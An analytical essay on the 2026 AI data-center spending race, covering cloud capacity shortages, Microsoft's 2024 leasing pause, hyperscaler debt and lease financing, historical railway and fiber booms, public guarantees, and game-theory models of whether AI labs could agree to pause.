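*AWS vs Azure vs Google Cloud* (Sean, 2026) describes all three big cloud companies as short of capacity in the third quarter of 2026. Microsoft has said the same of itself for more than a year. In the spring its engineers got more work out of existing machines and brought new ones into use sooner, and Hood reported that customers quickly bought the extra capacity. Azure's growth rose from 43% in that quarter to 48% in the next. If Microsoft had had idle machines, using them more efficiently wouldn't have increased its sales.

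Order books have grown too. Microsoft's backlog reached $678 billion at the end of June 2026, up 84% in a year, but it grew only 25% excluding OpenAI. This implies that OpenAI accounted for at least 70% of the increase, and OpenAI can pay only if its own sales keep growing. However, customers other than frontier labs accounted for all of the backlog's growth between March and June, and for nearly 90% of Microsoft's cloud revenue for the year. The backlog and the cloud revenue both include office software, so neither measures demand for AI alone.

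Google's cloud revenue rose 103% to $30.7 billion (Haranas, 2026, *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’*). Part of that came from selling systems built around Google's own chips. These sales are real demand, but Google doesn't need to build another data center for a system that a customer installs elsewhere.

Some signs of slower growth appeared in late 2026. Google's search revenue grew by 19% in the first quarter, 17% in the second and 12% in the third, Chittum reports, and Amazon's advertising business grew less than analysts expected. Alphabet and Amazon kept their 2026 spending plans and said they would spend more in 2027. This is fairly reasonable, because search and advertising pay for the data centers but mostly don't determine how many the cloud business needs. If anything, a company worried that AI is taking business from its search engine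 has more reason to invest in AI.

Anthropic's revenue growth also slowed, from about 40% a month between the start of the year and May to some 13% a month from then until the third quarter. At 13% a month, revenue would still more than quadruple in a year. Dario Amodei had deliberately ordered compute for growth slower than 40% a month. A company that had planned for 40% would have far too much compute.

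But present sales alone can't justify the spending. AWS's capital expenditure in the third quarter was $51.1 billion, more than the $46 billion it took in (Haranas, 2026, *AWS Vs. Microsoft Azure Vs. Google Cloud Q3 Earnings Face-Off*). If AWS grows by 40% over the next year, as Amazon thinks it can, it will add about $74 billion of yearly revenue, or 36 cents for each dollar it is investing at the present rate. That revenue would cover a year's investment in under three years, before running costs. With 20% growth it would take five and a half years, about as long as the servers last. The demand explanation therefore depends on forecasts of demand, and if it is right, spending should fall when those forecasts do.

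Hood made the same prediction in July, when an analyst asked how Microsoft would protect itself if the industry had overbuilt. About two-thirds of Microsoft's capital expenditure was going to chips and other short-lived equipment, which it can order fairly late. If demand changed, Hood said, "you just slow down". Satya Nadella added that everyone was reading about 1873, the year a railroad boom ended in a financial panic. Executives tend to tell shareholders that they are in control, and Hood did not mention the orders that Microsoft can no longer cancel. But she publicly committed the company to responding to forecasts, and investors will be able to check whether it does.

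### Telling rivalry from demand

Total spending can't show which explanation is right, however long it keeps rising. In the two-firm model used earlier, with a revenue forecast of *F*, each firm ends up spending

$$\frac{20+0.2F}{1-0.6}=50+0.5F$$

The right-hand side also describes two firms that ignore each other and respond more strongly to the forecast. An economist with perfect records of spending and forecasts couldn't tell the two pairs apart.

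Whether firms react to each other makes a difference when only one firm's forecast changes. Suppose one firm's forecast falls to 80 and the other's stays at 100. If they ignore each other, the first cuts its spending by 10 and the second keeps its spending the same. If they react to each other, the first cuts by 6.25 and the second cuts by 3.75, even though its own forecast hasn't changed.

Rental prices are another clue to whether demand or rivalry is driving construction. If companies built only to match their rivals, they would eventually have more machines than customers needed, and rents would fall. If customer demand is driving construction, rents should hold steady or rise. In July Hood cited prices in the spot market, where customers rent capacity at short notice, as a sign of the shortage. Rivalry has evidently not yet pushed construction past demand. But a shortage doesn't rule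 out rivalry, because firms can also compete to meet unmet demand. Some of that demand comes from labs spending investors' money to beat other labs, so it partly reflects rivalry among the cloud companies' customers.

Capital expenditure is growing both at companies that have customers waiting, such as Alphabet and Microsoft, and at companies that don't, such as Meta. In the third quarter of 2026, Alphabet's capital expenditure rose 114% from a year earlier and its cloud revenue rose 103%. Microsoft's capital expenditure rose 30%, though late deliveries and the change in lease accounting held that figure down, and Azure grew 48%. Meta's capital expenditure rose 80%, while its total revenue rose 26%.

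Meta has no cloud business on the scale of Alphabet's or Microsoft's, and it expects its returns on AI to take longer than those from its established business, according to EconoTimes' *Four Tech Giants Forecast Up to $740 Billion in 2026 Capital Spending* (2026). Waiting customers explain much of Alphabet's and Microsoft's spending, but much less of Meta's. Mark Zuckerberg's wish to be ready if superintelligence arrives early, and not to be left out, must explain more of it.

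Meta is also a useful case for the third claim, that firms keep spending after a forecast fails. It spent heavily on virtual reality for years, and that business still loses money. Gerut reports that Meta is now moving investment out of it to help pay for AI. So Meta did cut back, but only after a long time and when it had something else it wanted to fund.

### Microsoft's pause

Microsoft was the only hyperscaler to stop leasing new data centers, which it did in the middle of 2024. After ChatGPT came out, it had leased them faster than anyone. At the peak it held over 60% of the capacity that hyperscalers had leased in advance, according to *Microsoft's AI Strategy Deconstructed* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Xie, 2025), an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis.

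Microsoft's pullback became public over several months. In December 2024 it put later phases of a large Wisconsin project on hold. In February, Fortune (2025) reported that the brokerage TD Cowen had found Microsoft canceling leases. In March TD Cowen counted two gigawatts of abandoned projects in the US and Europe, according to Reuters' *Microsoft pulls back from more data center leases in US and Europe*. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft confirmed in April that it was "slowing or pausing some early-stage projects", including one in Ohio. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues estimate that Microsoft would otherwise have built more than 3.5 gigawatts of additional capacity by 2028.

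According to TD Cowen, Microsoft had more capacity coming than it forecast it would need, mainly because it had decided not to support more of OpenAI's training. OpenAI was taking that work to Oracle and others. The Decoder, citing SemiAnalysis, adds that Microsoft's own AI products were selling less well than the company had hoped.

Microsoft stopped signing leases when it expected less demand, even though it was a leader in the AI race, it had already spent heavily, and its rivals were still building. This is the clearest evidence against the claim that companies ignore revenue forecasts.

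The change did not show up in Microsoft's capital expenditure. Throughout the pause, the company kept to its plan to spend $80 billion in the fiscal year, and in January 2025 Nadella was still talking about "exponentially more demand". Spending on data centers already under way kept the total up. A general downturn in AI could begin the same way, with companies quietly letting letters of intent lapse while capital expenditure sets new records.

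Microsoft's rivals didn't cut back when it did. Google took over some of the capacity Microsoft gave up abroad, and other sites went to Oracle, Meta, Amazon and the specialist cloud company CoreWeave. If companies mainly copied each other's spending, the leader's retreat should have made some of them more cautious. But much of the demand Microsoft lost went to these rivals, which gave them their own reason to build, and its retreat also freed scarce sites. The episode is therefore imperfect evidence, but it still counts against the strongest version of the rivalry explanation, in which each company's spending depends mainly on everyone else's.

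### Whether waiting was punished

By October 2025 Microsoft had changed its mind and planned to raise its AI capacity by 80% within the fiscal year. "We know we're behind", Hood said, according to Directions on Microsoft. The capacity shortage came a little over a year after the leasing stopped, about the delay that lead times for data centers would suggest.

Microsoft had to ration its computing capacity, and it put its own products, such as Copilot and the programming site GitHub, ahead of Azure's customers. It also rented machines from specialist cloud companies and resold them, paying those companies a profit margin on capacity it could have owned. The contracts that were delayed into 2027 were for this kind of rented capacity, so the October 2026 cut in Microsoft's spending plan was probably partly a late result of the pause.

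Microsoft's largest loss on paper is the business that went to Oracle. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues estimate that Oracle signed more than $420 billion of contracts with OpenAI within a year, worth about $150 billion in gross profit. Spread over five years, that is $30 billion a year, compared with the $194 billion of gross profit Microsoft made in fiscal 2025.

Oracle gets that profit only if OpenAI pays. On these figures, Oracle's costs would be about $270 billion, so it would lose money if OpenAI paid less than 64% of what it had promised and Oracle couldn't cut its costs or find another tenant. Microsoft left that risk to Oracle partly on purpose, because OpenAI would have provided close to half of Azure's revenue within a few years, at lower returns than Microsoft is used to. That October, Nadella said Microsoft was willing to walk away from business that was too concentrated, according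 to CRN's *Microsoft Q1 Earnings*.

Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues nevertheless blame slow construction and a lack of belief in AI, and write that Microsoft gave up a large part of the market forever. Later events make "forever" look too strong. OpenAI signed up for another $250 billion of Azure services. Microsoft added a gigawatt of capacity between April and June 2026, and at that rate it could build the 3.5 gigawatts it paused in less than a year. In the third quarter of 2026, it was also the only one of the four whose operations brought in more cash than it invested.

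Market shares don't show a clear penalty for waiting either. *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) reports that Google gained three percentage points in the year to the third quarter of 2026, while Amazon lost three and Microsoft also lost some. Google had picked up capacity Microsoft didn't want, but Amazon lost share without a comparable pause, and Microsoft was growing faster than Amazon. Microsoft seems to have lost a good deal of revenue in 2025 and 2026 by waiting, but to have kept its place in the market.

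It could recover partly because it never fully stopped building. It had hundreds of data centers, a large customer base and tens of billions of dollars of construction under way. A company that had paused before building anything would have had no existing data centers to get more capacity from and less to offer OpenAI.

Apple comes closer to having waited from the start. Its accounts show about $12.7 billion of capital expenditure for the year to September 2025, when Microsoft was spending $34.9 billion in a single quarter. Apple sells devices rather than computing capacity, so it had no cloud customers to lose. When it needed better models, it went to Google, a competitor, and in January 2026 the two companies announced that Google's Gemini models would form the basis of Apple's next generation of AI.

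Buying late is a reasonable strategy for a company that only wants to use AI, because several labs sell models of similar quality and prices for a given level of ability are falling. The cost to Apple would be the fees it pays Google and the sales it loses when customers choose another phone for its AI, and Apple publishes neither figure. Apple would be much worse off if one lab pulled far ahead and kept its best model for its own products. Apple's experience so far shows that a company can stay in business without joining the race, but it is a poor guide for Amazon or OpenAI, because their business is selling AI to companies like Apple.

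Anthropic bought computing capacity more cautiously than OpenAI and had less of it, but still overtook OpenAI in sales to businesses. It covered its later shortage with expensive short-term rentals. Some of that capacity came from SpaceX, which owns the competing lab xAI and, by Haranas's account, has become one of the world's ten largest cloud providers. Anthropic could make up for its caution only because another company had built more capacity than it needed.

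## How far lenders and shareholders will go

Rivals can keep matching each other's spending only while someone pays for it. For years the hyperscalers paid out of their own earnings, so nobody outside the companies could stop the spending by withholding money. By late 2026 they also needed money from lenders and new shareholders, who can stop providing it when they lose faith in the forecast.

Fitzgerald puts the combined free cash flow (cash from operations minus capital expenditure) of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta at $62.4 billion for the 12 months to September 2026, down 70% from $209.1 billion a year earlier. For the 12 months to June 2026, it was still $150.6 billion. This means the four companies' free cash flow was $88 billion lower in the third quarter of 2026 than in the same quarter of 2025.

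Quarterly free cash flow was negative at Amazon, Alphabet and Meta. Alphabet's shortfall of $9.1 billion included a European Commission fine and the cost of building up a stock of chip systems to sell, so part of it may not recur. Free cash flow at the other two had been weakening for longer. Amazon's was already negative by $7.6 billion over the 12 months to June, CFO Dive reports, and Meta's fell by 91% in the second quarter, to $784 million.

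*AI Infrastructure Investment To Exceed $1.3 Trillion By 2027* (August 2026), by the credit rating firm S&P Global Ratings, projects negative free cash flow in 2026 and 2027 at all six companies it covers, including Oracle and SpaceX, with no recovery until 2029. In *Who pays for the AI revolution?*, Matt Brill (2026) expects free cash flow to reach a low of about −$200 billion in 2027 and turn positive by 2029. Brill manages bonds at Invesco, which may hold some of these companies' debt.

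Both forecasts assume that capital spending will soon grow more slowly, but rivalry could prevent that. If the companies spend $1 trillion in 2027, every ten percentage points of extra growth in 2028 would add $100 billion to what they have to raise.

### From cash to borrowed money

The five largest hyperscalers took on new debt equal to 9% of their capital expenditure in fiscal 2024 and 32% in the year to mid-2026, according to FactSet (2026), a financial data company. By Brill's count, Amazon sold about $99 billion of bonds in 2026, Alphabet sold $80 billion, Meta and Oracle sold $25 billion each, and Microsoft sold none.

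Lenders usually compare debt with EBITDA, a company's yearly earnings before interest, taxes and equipment depreciation. Brill finds the hyperscalers' position reassuring because their debt has risen by $365 billion since the end of 2024 while their EBITDA has risen by $323 billion. But EBITDA excludes the cost of replacing servers, which make up most of what these companies now buy. If 65% of the four companies' 2026 spending goes on equipment that lasts six years, that year's purchases alone add almost $80 billion to annual depreciation.

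FactSet puts the five companies' total debt at about $700 billion. Each company except Oracle owes around one year's EBITDA or less. If lenders let the combined ratio of debt to EBITDA rise from 1 to 1.5, the companies could borrow another $350 billion, enough to cover the whole shortfall Brill expects in 2027 and part of the following year's.

Hyperscalers have less room to borrow once their leases are counted. BIS's *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which a hyperscaler and its partners set up a separate company and put in some of the money. The company borrows the rest, often from private credit funds (which lend directly to businesses), and builds the data center. The hyperscaler then signs a long lease, and its rent repays the lenders. Most of the debt stays off the hyperscaler's own balance sheet, but BIS calls it "shadow borrowing" because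 it commits the hyperscaler much as its own debt would.

Leasing makes free cash flow look better during construction. If a hyperscaler builds a $10 billion data center itself, its free cash flow drops by $10 billion before the site opens. If it leases the same site for 20 years from a company that needs a 7% return, it pays nothing until the opening and then about $940 million a year, or $18.9 billion in all. FactSet estimates that the five companies have signed about $820 billion of leases not yet on their balance sheets, which is more than their debt.

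Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees (2026) report in *Financing the AI boom*, a BIS bulletin, that private credit funds had lent more than $200 billion to AI-related companies by the start of 2026, up from almost nothing in 2010. The funds charged these companies about 6.2 percentage points above the benchmark rate, compared with 6.1 for other borrowers. The researchers see a conflict between lenders, who treat AI companies as ordinary risks, and shareholders, who pay prices that assume extraordinary profits. They conclude that either lenders are underestimating the risk or shareholders are expecting too much.

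Lenders and shareholders could both be right, though. A lender earns the same interest however well the borrower does, so an AI company and a furniture maker that are equally likely to default should pay the same rate, even if the AI company might be worth 20 times as much in ten years. The category also includes many data and cloud businesses that have little to do with building for frontier labs.

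Selling new shares was the last step. In June 2026, Alphabet priced a sale of $84.75 billion, the largest ever by a listed company. About $40 billion was mainly to cover taxes on employees' share awards, and the other $44.75 billion was for general purposes such as AI investment. FactSet thinks Alphabet wanted the money before Anthropic and OpenAI sold their own shares to the public, which suggests that rivals may try to preempt each other in raising money too.

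### Lenders lose confidence first

Relying on debt makes investment more sensitive to forecasts, because a lender has much less to gain than a shareholder. Suppose a lender charges 7% on a loan of 100, would recover 40 if the borrower failed, and could earn 4% safely elsewhere. The loan is worthwhile only if the chance of failure is below 4.5%. A shareholder who puts in 100, and would get back either 300 or nothing, can accept up to a 65% chance of failure. News that raised the risk from 3% to 10% would matter little to the shareholder, but the lender would refuse the loan or demand about 11% interest.

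The weakest borrowers are already under pressure. Jones's *Top hyperscalers likely to have more AI-linked debt than now known* (2026) reports that bonds of specialist cloud companies such as CoreWeave had fallen to "increasingly stressed levels" by October. In July, S&P cut Oracle's rating to BBB−, the lowest investment grade. Many funds are not allowed to hold anything lower, so another cut could force them to sell. Oracle has about $117 billion of dollar bonds in the main indexes, according to 鲍's *标普罕见拉响AI基建信用警报*, a Chinese account of S&P's limits for each company.

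鲍 also reports that none of the six hyperscalers discloses its return on AI investment, even though S&P considers that return crucial to the ratings. S&P assumes that the companies know what they are doing and that their investments will pay off, so lenders who rely on its ratings are relying partly on the companies' own confidence.

The larger companies can still borrow easily. Amazon could lose its AA rating around 2027 if its profits don't rise or its spending doesn't slow, but it would still be a strong borrower with an A. Investors' orders for a recent $25 billion Amazon bond were 2.5 times the amount for sale, down from 3.2 times for its March issue. For now, lenders are changing their terms more than refusing to lend. Brill says they have begun to prefer completed data centers to those under construction, and to ask for faster repayment and stronger leases.

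### Whether shareholders restrain spending

Meta's shares fell 7% on October 22, 2026, the day after it reported better sales and profits than analysts expected. It had raised the low end of its spending forecast for the year by $5 billion, given no figure for 2027 and said it would "continue investing aggressively". If Meta was worth $1.5 trillion, its value fell by $105 billion, 21 times the increase in the forecast. Shareholders were probably reacting to what Meta might spend in 2027 and later, although other news in the results could have contributed.

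A fall of this size does little to stop a company from spending. To raise the same amount by selling new shares, Meta would have to sell 7.5% more of them. It also has over $82 billion in cash and securities, according to *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club* (Phillips, 2026). If capital expenditure exceeded cash from operations by $15 billion a quarter, this reserve would cover the gap for about 16 months without any borrowing. Phillips also reports that Meta is creating a new class of shares that would let it raise money without weakening Mark Zuckerberg's voting control.

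Yet shareholders have changed Zuckerberg's mind before. In October 2022 Meta said it would invest $34 billion to $39 billion the following year, while its revenue was shrinking, and its shares lost almost a quarter of their value in a day, leaving them more than 70% below their peak. Within four months Meta had laid off 11,000 people and cut the plan to $30 billion to $33 billion, and it eventually spent about $28 billion. Zuckerberg had as many votes then, but much of his wealth was in Meta shares and many employees took part of their pay in them, so a collapse hurt in ways that a 7% fall does not.

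Investors seem to object mainly to spending without visible revenue. FactSet found that Alphabet, whose cloud business was growing fastest, was the only one of the five hyperscalers whose shares beat the S&P 500 in the year to July 2026. Meta's shares rose by 17% in the first half of that month, after reports that it might rent out spare computing capacity. Pressure from investors pushes a company to connect its spending to sales, but it may not reduce the industry's total spending. Investors moved some of their money from the hyperscalers' shares to those of the chipmakers that supply them.

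### British railways in the 1840s

Two earlier building booms show what can happen when the money runs out. In the 1840s, British railway companies competed for territory because they believed that whoever served a district first would keep most of its traffic. Parliament had to approve each line, and established companies proposed branches and duplicate routes partly to keep others out. Promoters rushed some 800 schemes to the government before a deadline on November 30, 1845.

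The revenue forecast failed. Odlyzko (2010), in *Collective Hallucinations and Inefficient Markets*, argues that reliable figures already showed demand would be too low to produce the expected profits. Investors ignored these figures for several years, until the new lines opened and traffic fell short.

British railway share prices peaked in the summer of 1845 and fell by about two-thirds over the next five years. Construction spending, however, kept growing until 1847, when it equaled about 7% of national income. Investors had typically paid only a small deposit on each share and owed the rest in installments, which the company could demand as it built. These obligations, like an AI lab's committed costs, kept construction going for two years after share prices peaked.

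The railway boom ended because money ran short. A financial crisis in 1847 made it hard for shareholders to pay the installments on their shares, and dividends fell as the new lines opened. Companies never built about a third of the mileage Parliament had approved, and an 1850 act made it easier to abandon unbuilt lines.

Britain's railway network still tripled, from about 2,000 miles in 1843 to about 6,000 in 1850, and many of the lines carry trains today. But the rivalry was wasteful. In *The World's First Railway System*, Casson (2009) designed an alternative network using only what planners knew at the time, and estimated that 13,000 miles could have done the work of the 20,000 that existed by 1914.

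### Telecom fiber around 2000

In the late 1990s WorldCom, Qwest, Level 3, Global Crossing and others laid competing long-distance fiber-optic networks. Each expected to win a large share of the market. The industry often repeated a claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, which would mean growing more than twelvefold a year.

That had been roughly true in 1995 and 1996. But Coffman and Odlyzko found in *The Size and Growth Rate of the Internet* (1998) that traffic was only about doubling each year. If a full network expanded twelvefold a year while traffic doubled, it would be about a sixth full after one year and less than 3% full after two. Estimates from 2001 and 2002 put the share of fiber in use below 5%. Some of the unused fiber was a sensible precaution, since digging a trench costs much more than laying extra strands in it.

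Investment kept rising until 2000, about three years after traffic growth had slowed and two years after the slowdown had been reported publicly. Building stopped when share prices collapsed and lenders refused to refinance companies that were losing money. Global Crossing and WorldCom both went bankrupt in 2002. Their fiber stayed in the ground, and later owners could buy it cheaply and multiply its capacity by installing newer equipment at each end.

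In both booms, disappointing evidence alone did not stop construction. It stopped after the evidence had reached the people providing the money.

### Why AI could go differently

Overbuilding, as the fiber companies did, would cost far more with chips. If an industry builds 20 times the capacity it needs and demand doubles every year, demand will catch up in a little over four years. Fiber would still be nearly as useful by then, but a server would have used up 72% of its six-year life.

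One advantage of servers' short lives is that a surplus doesn't last. Unused fiber discouraged new construction for years, but after an AI bust, most of the surplus servers would be out of use within six years, and the surviving companies would have to buy new ones.

The main AI builders also have much more money than the railway and fiber companies did. *The Price of Intelligence* (S&P Global, 2026) reports that large American companies held cash equal to 3.3 times their yearly capital expenditure in 2021, three times the level at the dot-com peak. That ratio has been falling since. *美联储重磅报告* (樊, 2026) reports the Federal Reserve's view that AI investment may soon outpace the telecom boom of the 1990s, and that strong cash flows had reduced the hyperscalers' need for debt at least until 2026.

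Rich builders are less likely to go bankrupt, but they can keep spending longer after a forecast fails. S&P Global finds that capital spending cycles turn when the next investment no longer earns more than it costs to finance. Global Crossing had to stop when its lenders decided it had reached that point. Amazon could keep spending from its retail and cloud income, especially if it thought that stopping would lose customers to Microsoft. Its growing use of debt makes such continued spending less likely than in 2024.

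Unlike the telecom companies, AI companies also have customers for what they have built. Most of the fiber was unused in 2001, while the large cloud companies were short of capacity in late 2026. That shortage makes an immediate repeat of the telecom bust unlikely, but it is weak evidence that there will be customers for the capacity due to open in 2028 and 2029.

### Who would bear the loss

Shareholders would lose first, including anyone whose pension is invested in the main stock indexes. A wide range of lenders would lose next, and the Federal Reserve first examined their exposure closely in November 2026. *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that borrowing for advanced computing had passed $680 billion for the year by October, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023. This borrowing made up about 31% of the bonds sold by investment-grade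 companies outside finance.

High-yield bond funds, life insurers and private lenders hold the riskier debt of data center developers. The largest American banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to technology firms, developers, private credit funds and electric utilities. The Fed also found that seven companies, including Nvidia and Broadcom, together have more than $3 trillion of commitments that don't count as debt: leases that have not begun, unconditional purchase contracts, and guarantees.

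The $3 trillion is a maximum, not a forecast of losses. A guarantee costs nothing unless the tenant defaults, and a company that has to buy chips gets the chips in return. The Bank of England, which also counts ordinary debt, puts the hyperscalers' potential exposure at just over $4 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026). Investors can't easily tell which of them would lose money if a particular lab stopped paying, and Michael Barr, a Fed governor, warned that this uncertainty could make a sell-off worse.

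People with no investments could suffer too. Aldasoro and colleagues compared earlier investment booms and found that economic growth slowed by more than one percentage point on average in the year after a boom ended. The sharpest slowdown followed the American dot-com boom, although that boom was small relative to the economy.

### The dispute over public guarantees

In November 2025, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said in an interview that the federal government could provide "the backstop, the guarantee" that would allow companies to finance chips. When the interviewer asked whether she meant a federal backstop for chip investment, she replied, "Exactly". The next day Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI did not have or want government guarantees for its data centers, and that taxpayers should not bail out companies that make bad decisions. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser,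 said there would be no federal bailout of AI.

US senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) was not satisfied and wrote to Altman in January to ask for a clearer commitment. Nine days before Friar's interview, OpenAI had asked the White House to extend a 35% tax credit for chip factories to AI data centers. It also suggested grants, loans and loan guarantees for American manufacturers, including makers of grid equipment. Warren pointed out that Altman had turned down guarantees for OpenAI's own data centers but not industry-wide support that would benefit OpenAI.

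OpenAI's requests carried different risks. If the borrower defaults, a loan guarantee for a transformer factory leaves the taxpayer with a factory whose products any electricity user might need, while a guarantee on chips leaves equipment that loses value every year. A tax credit makes building cheaper but doesn't protect anyone if demand falls short. Only a guarantee, or the expectation of a rescue, removes the lender's reason to be careful.

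Lenders can change their behavior without a written promise of a rescue. Suppose a borrower has a 20% chance of failing, lenders would recover 40% of their money if it failed, and they want an expected return of 4%. A rescue would repay them in full, with interest.

| Lenders' estimate of the chance of a rescue | Interest rate they need | Yearly interest on $10 billion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | $2.0 billion |
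| 50% | 11.1% | $1.1 billion |
| Certain | 4% | $0.4 billion |

An expected rescue can also keep a project going after its forecast has proved wrong. Suppose finishing a data center costs another $10 billion, and it now has only a 30% chance of being worth $25 billion and a 70% chance of being worth nothing. Its expected value is $7.5 billion, so the company should stop. No lender would fund it at any interest rate, because even taking the whole $25 billion in the good case would return only $7.5 billion on average. If the government guarantees the loan, lenders will provide the money at 4%. The owners then expect to gain $4.4 billion by finishing, while taxpayers expect to lose $7.3 billion.

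Rivalry makes this worse, because a government is more likely to rescue an industry than a single company. Acharya and Yorulmazer showed in *Too Many to Fail* (2007) that banks have a reason to take the same risks if they expect a rescue only when many fail together. An AI lab that borrowed cautiously would gain little from such a policy and would have to compete with labs that borrowed cheaply.

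Bond prices suggest that lenders do not expect every company to be rescued. If they did, the price of CoreWeave's debt would not have fallen to stressed levels. Lenders may have more faith in a rescue of the largest companies, but those companies can borrow cheaply on their profits alone, so their interest rates don't show whether lenders expect one.

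## Whether rivals could agree to wait

A spending race could end if investors withheld their money or if the companies agreed to slow down. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, a questioner asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so," Hassabis replied. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that he would prefer that as well, but that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) starts from these remarks and models why such an agreement is hard to reach.

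Hassabis and Amodei may have been describing different games. Hassabis's answer fits an assurance game, because he said he would pause if he knew his rivals would. Amodei's preference for a joint pause fits either an assurance game or a prisoner's dilemma, but the word "enforceable" suggests the latter, in which each company would break the agreement if it could. Neither remark is strong evidence that the speaker would pause, since a company that intended to keep going would also benefit from persuading its rivals to stop.

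The prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game need different remedies. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma between two data center builders, proof that the rival is waiting won't stop a firm from building, because it still does better by building, so someone has to punish it for doing so. A fine of 10 for building alone would turn their game into the assurance game from the same example. Each firm would then need only enough confidence that the other will wait.

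### When two racing firms would stop

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms improve their technology at the same steady speed, and either can stop for good. A firm earns more as its own technology improves and less as its rival's does. The further the leader advances, the higher the risk of a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits. Only developing the technology creates this risk, so if both firms stop, they are safe and keep earning from what they have built.

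A firm whose rival has stopped compares the growth of its profits with the risk of losing them. In one of the paper's examples, a firm's own development raises its profits at a rate *α*, while the disaster rate starts at *λ*<sub>0</sub> and grows at a rate *κ*. The firm should stop when the disaster rate reaches *α*, after a time

$$\tau=\frac{1}{\kappa}\ln\frac{\alpha}{\lambda_0}$$

Suppose *α* is 50% a year, and the disaster rate starts at 5% a year and doubles every year. The firm then stops after 3.3 years. But if its rival's development lowers its profits by 25% a year, racing together raises each firm's profits by only 25% a year, and the pair would do best to stop after 2.3 years. The game therefore changes as the risk grows:

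| Years into the race | Yearly disaster rate | Best for the two together | Best for one firm if the other stops | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2.3 | 5% to 25% | Race | Race | No conflict |
| 2.3 to 3.3 | 25% to 50% | Stop | Race | Prisoner's dilemma |
| After 3.3 | Above 50% | Stop | Stop | Assurance game |

If each firm sees at once when the other stops, both will stop by 3.3 years. By that point, each firm knows that if it stops, its rival will notice and would rather stop too than race on alone. This is a modest success, because the chance of disaster by then is 48%, compared with 25% if they had stopped a year earlier. The firms also count only their own lost profits, not the harm to others.

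Competition for customers can make firms stop later. In another of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, firms stop at a disaster rate of 30% a year if customers always split evenly between them. If customers respond moderately to quality, the firms may keep going until the rate reaches 80%.

Both firms also know the disaster rate, but real labs disagree about it. If Anthropic put the rate at 60% and a rival put it at 10%, the rival would keep racing and Anthropic would gain little by stopping.

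### Slow news and low trust

Labs can't see inside each other, so they may take time to notice that a rival has stopped. Until they do, the firm that stopped loses ground and still faces the risk its rival is creating. If news travels slowly enough, both firms may race forever. For a race in which the disaster rate stays at a constant *λ*, above the point where the firms would like to stop, Fudenberg and Koh find that this can happen when the average delay is longer than

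$$\frac{\lambda-\alpha+\beta}{r\alpha}$$

Here *β* is the rate at which a rival's progress lowers a firm's profits, and *r* is the discount rate. With the paper's values (*λ* of 100% a year, *α* of 50%, *β* of 25% and *r* of 10%), the limit is 15 years. It falls to about two and a half years if the disaster rate is only just above *α* and firms discount the future by 20% a year. Rivals would probably notice sooner than that if a leading lab had stopped improving its models, so a delay in noticing is, by itself, a weak explanation for the race.

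Low trust is a better one. Suppose each firm thinks there is an 8% chance that its rival weighs risks the same way and a 92% chance that the rival would never stop. The table applies the paper's formulas to this case and gives the value of each choice in years of current profit.

| Average delay before a firm notices a stop | Keep racing | Stop on an agreed date | Let the rival stop on that date, then follow | Stop first, with no agreement |
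|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 1.18 | 1.51 | 1.46 | 0.89 |
| 1 year | 1.18 | 1.51 | 1.65 | 1.07 |
| 3 months | 1.18 | 1.51 | 1.82 | 1.31 |

If each firm needs three years to detect whether its rival has stopped, the two can keep an agreement to stop on a certain date, although they might also race forever. If detection takes one year, the agreement fails. Each firm can let the date pass, check whether its rival stopped, and then follow without having taken much extra risk, so neither stops. If detection takes three months, a firm does better by stopping first than by racing, because a sensible rival will see it and follow soon. Faster detection therefore makes the race harder to stop at first, and easier only once the delay is short enough.

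Detection can't completely replace trust. With these values, a firm that thinks there is less than about a 5% chance that its rival is sensible won't stop first, even if the rival would notice instantly. If the disaster rate is 55% a year instead of 100%, the threshold rises to about 16%, because racing is less dangerous.

To detect violations, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) proposed that each lab give outside evaluators roughly the access of an employee, so that they could check its safety commitments and report incidents. Anthropic has begun to do this. If its rivals did too, the labs could learn of a broken promise within weeks, as in the bottom row of the table. Evaluators at Anthropic alone can reassure its rivals but can't tell Anthropic what those rivals are doing.

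### A loss that everyone shares

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms become more willing to stop as the danger grows. David Tan reaches nearly the opposite conclusion in the preemption model mentioned earlier, where second place is worth about zero.

In a simplified example, the first company to deploy human-level AI wins 100 if nothing goes wrong, and deployment costs 10. There is a 20% chance of a disaster that costs each company 1,000, whichever of them deployed. Going first is worth 80 − 10 − 200, or −130. Coming second is worth −200, because the follower faces the same risk of disaster and wins nothing. So the company deploys, although it expects a loss either way. If the disaster cost 10,000, the two figures would be −1,930 and −2,000. Going first would still be better by 70, because the expected loss from a disaster is the same in both cases.

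Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the range of cases in which companies deploy at an expected loss. This range widens as the disaster gets worse. The cancellation depends on the rival deploying anyway. If the rival held back, the company would be choosing between −130 and zero, and it would wait. Tan accepts this and contrasts the result with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which companies choose whether to race at all and a large enough danger makes cooperation stable. In Tan's model, the companies are already racing and treat each other's progress as given.

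If a lab thinks it is safer than its rival, the disaster no longer cancels out, and a worse disaster gives the lab more reason to deploy first. Suppose the lab thinks there is a 20% chance of disaster if it deploys first but 40% if its rival does. The advantage of going first rises from 70 to 270 when the disaster means a loss of 1,000, and to 2,070 when the loss is 10,000.

Tan proposes two remedies. One is to make the company that deployed pay for a disaster. In the simplified example, a charge of more than 350 makes it better to wait. In general, Tan sets the charge at twice one company's loss, which is the harm to both. A company facing this charge would go first only if the prize were worth the whole risk. The other remedy is to share the prize. If the winner had to give its rival 44% of the prize, a company would no longer gain by going first, however large the disaster.

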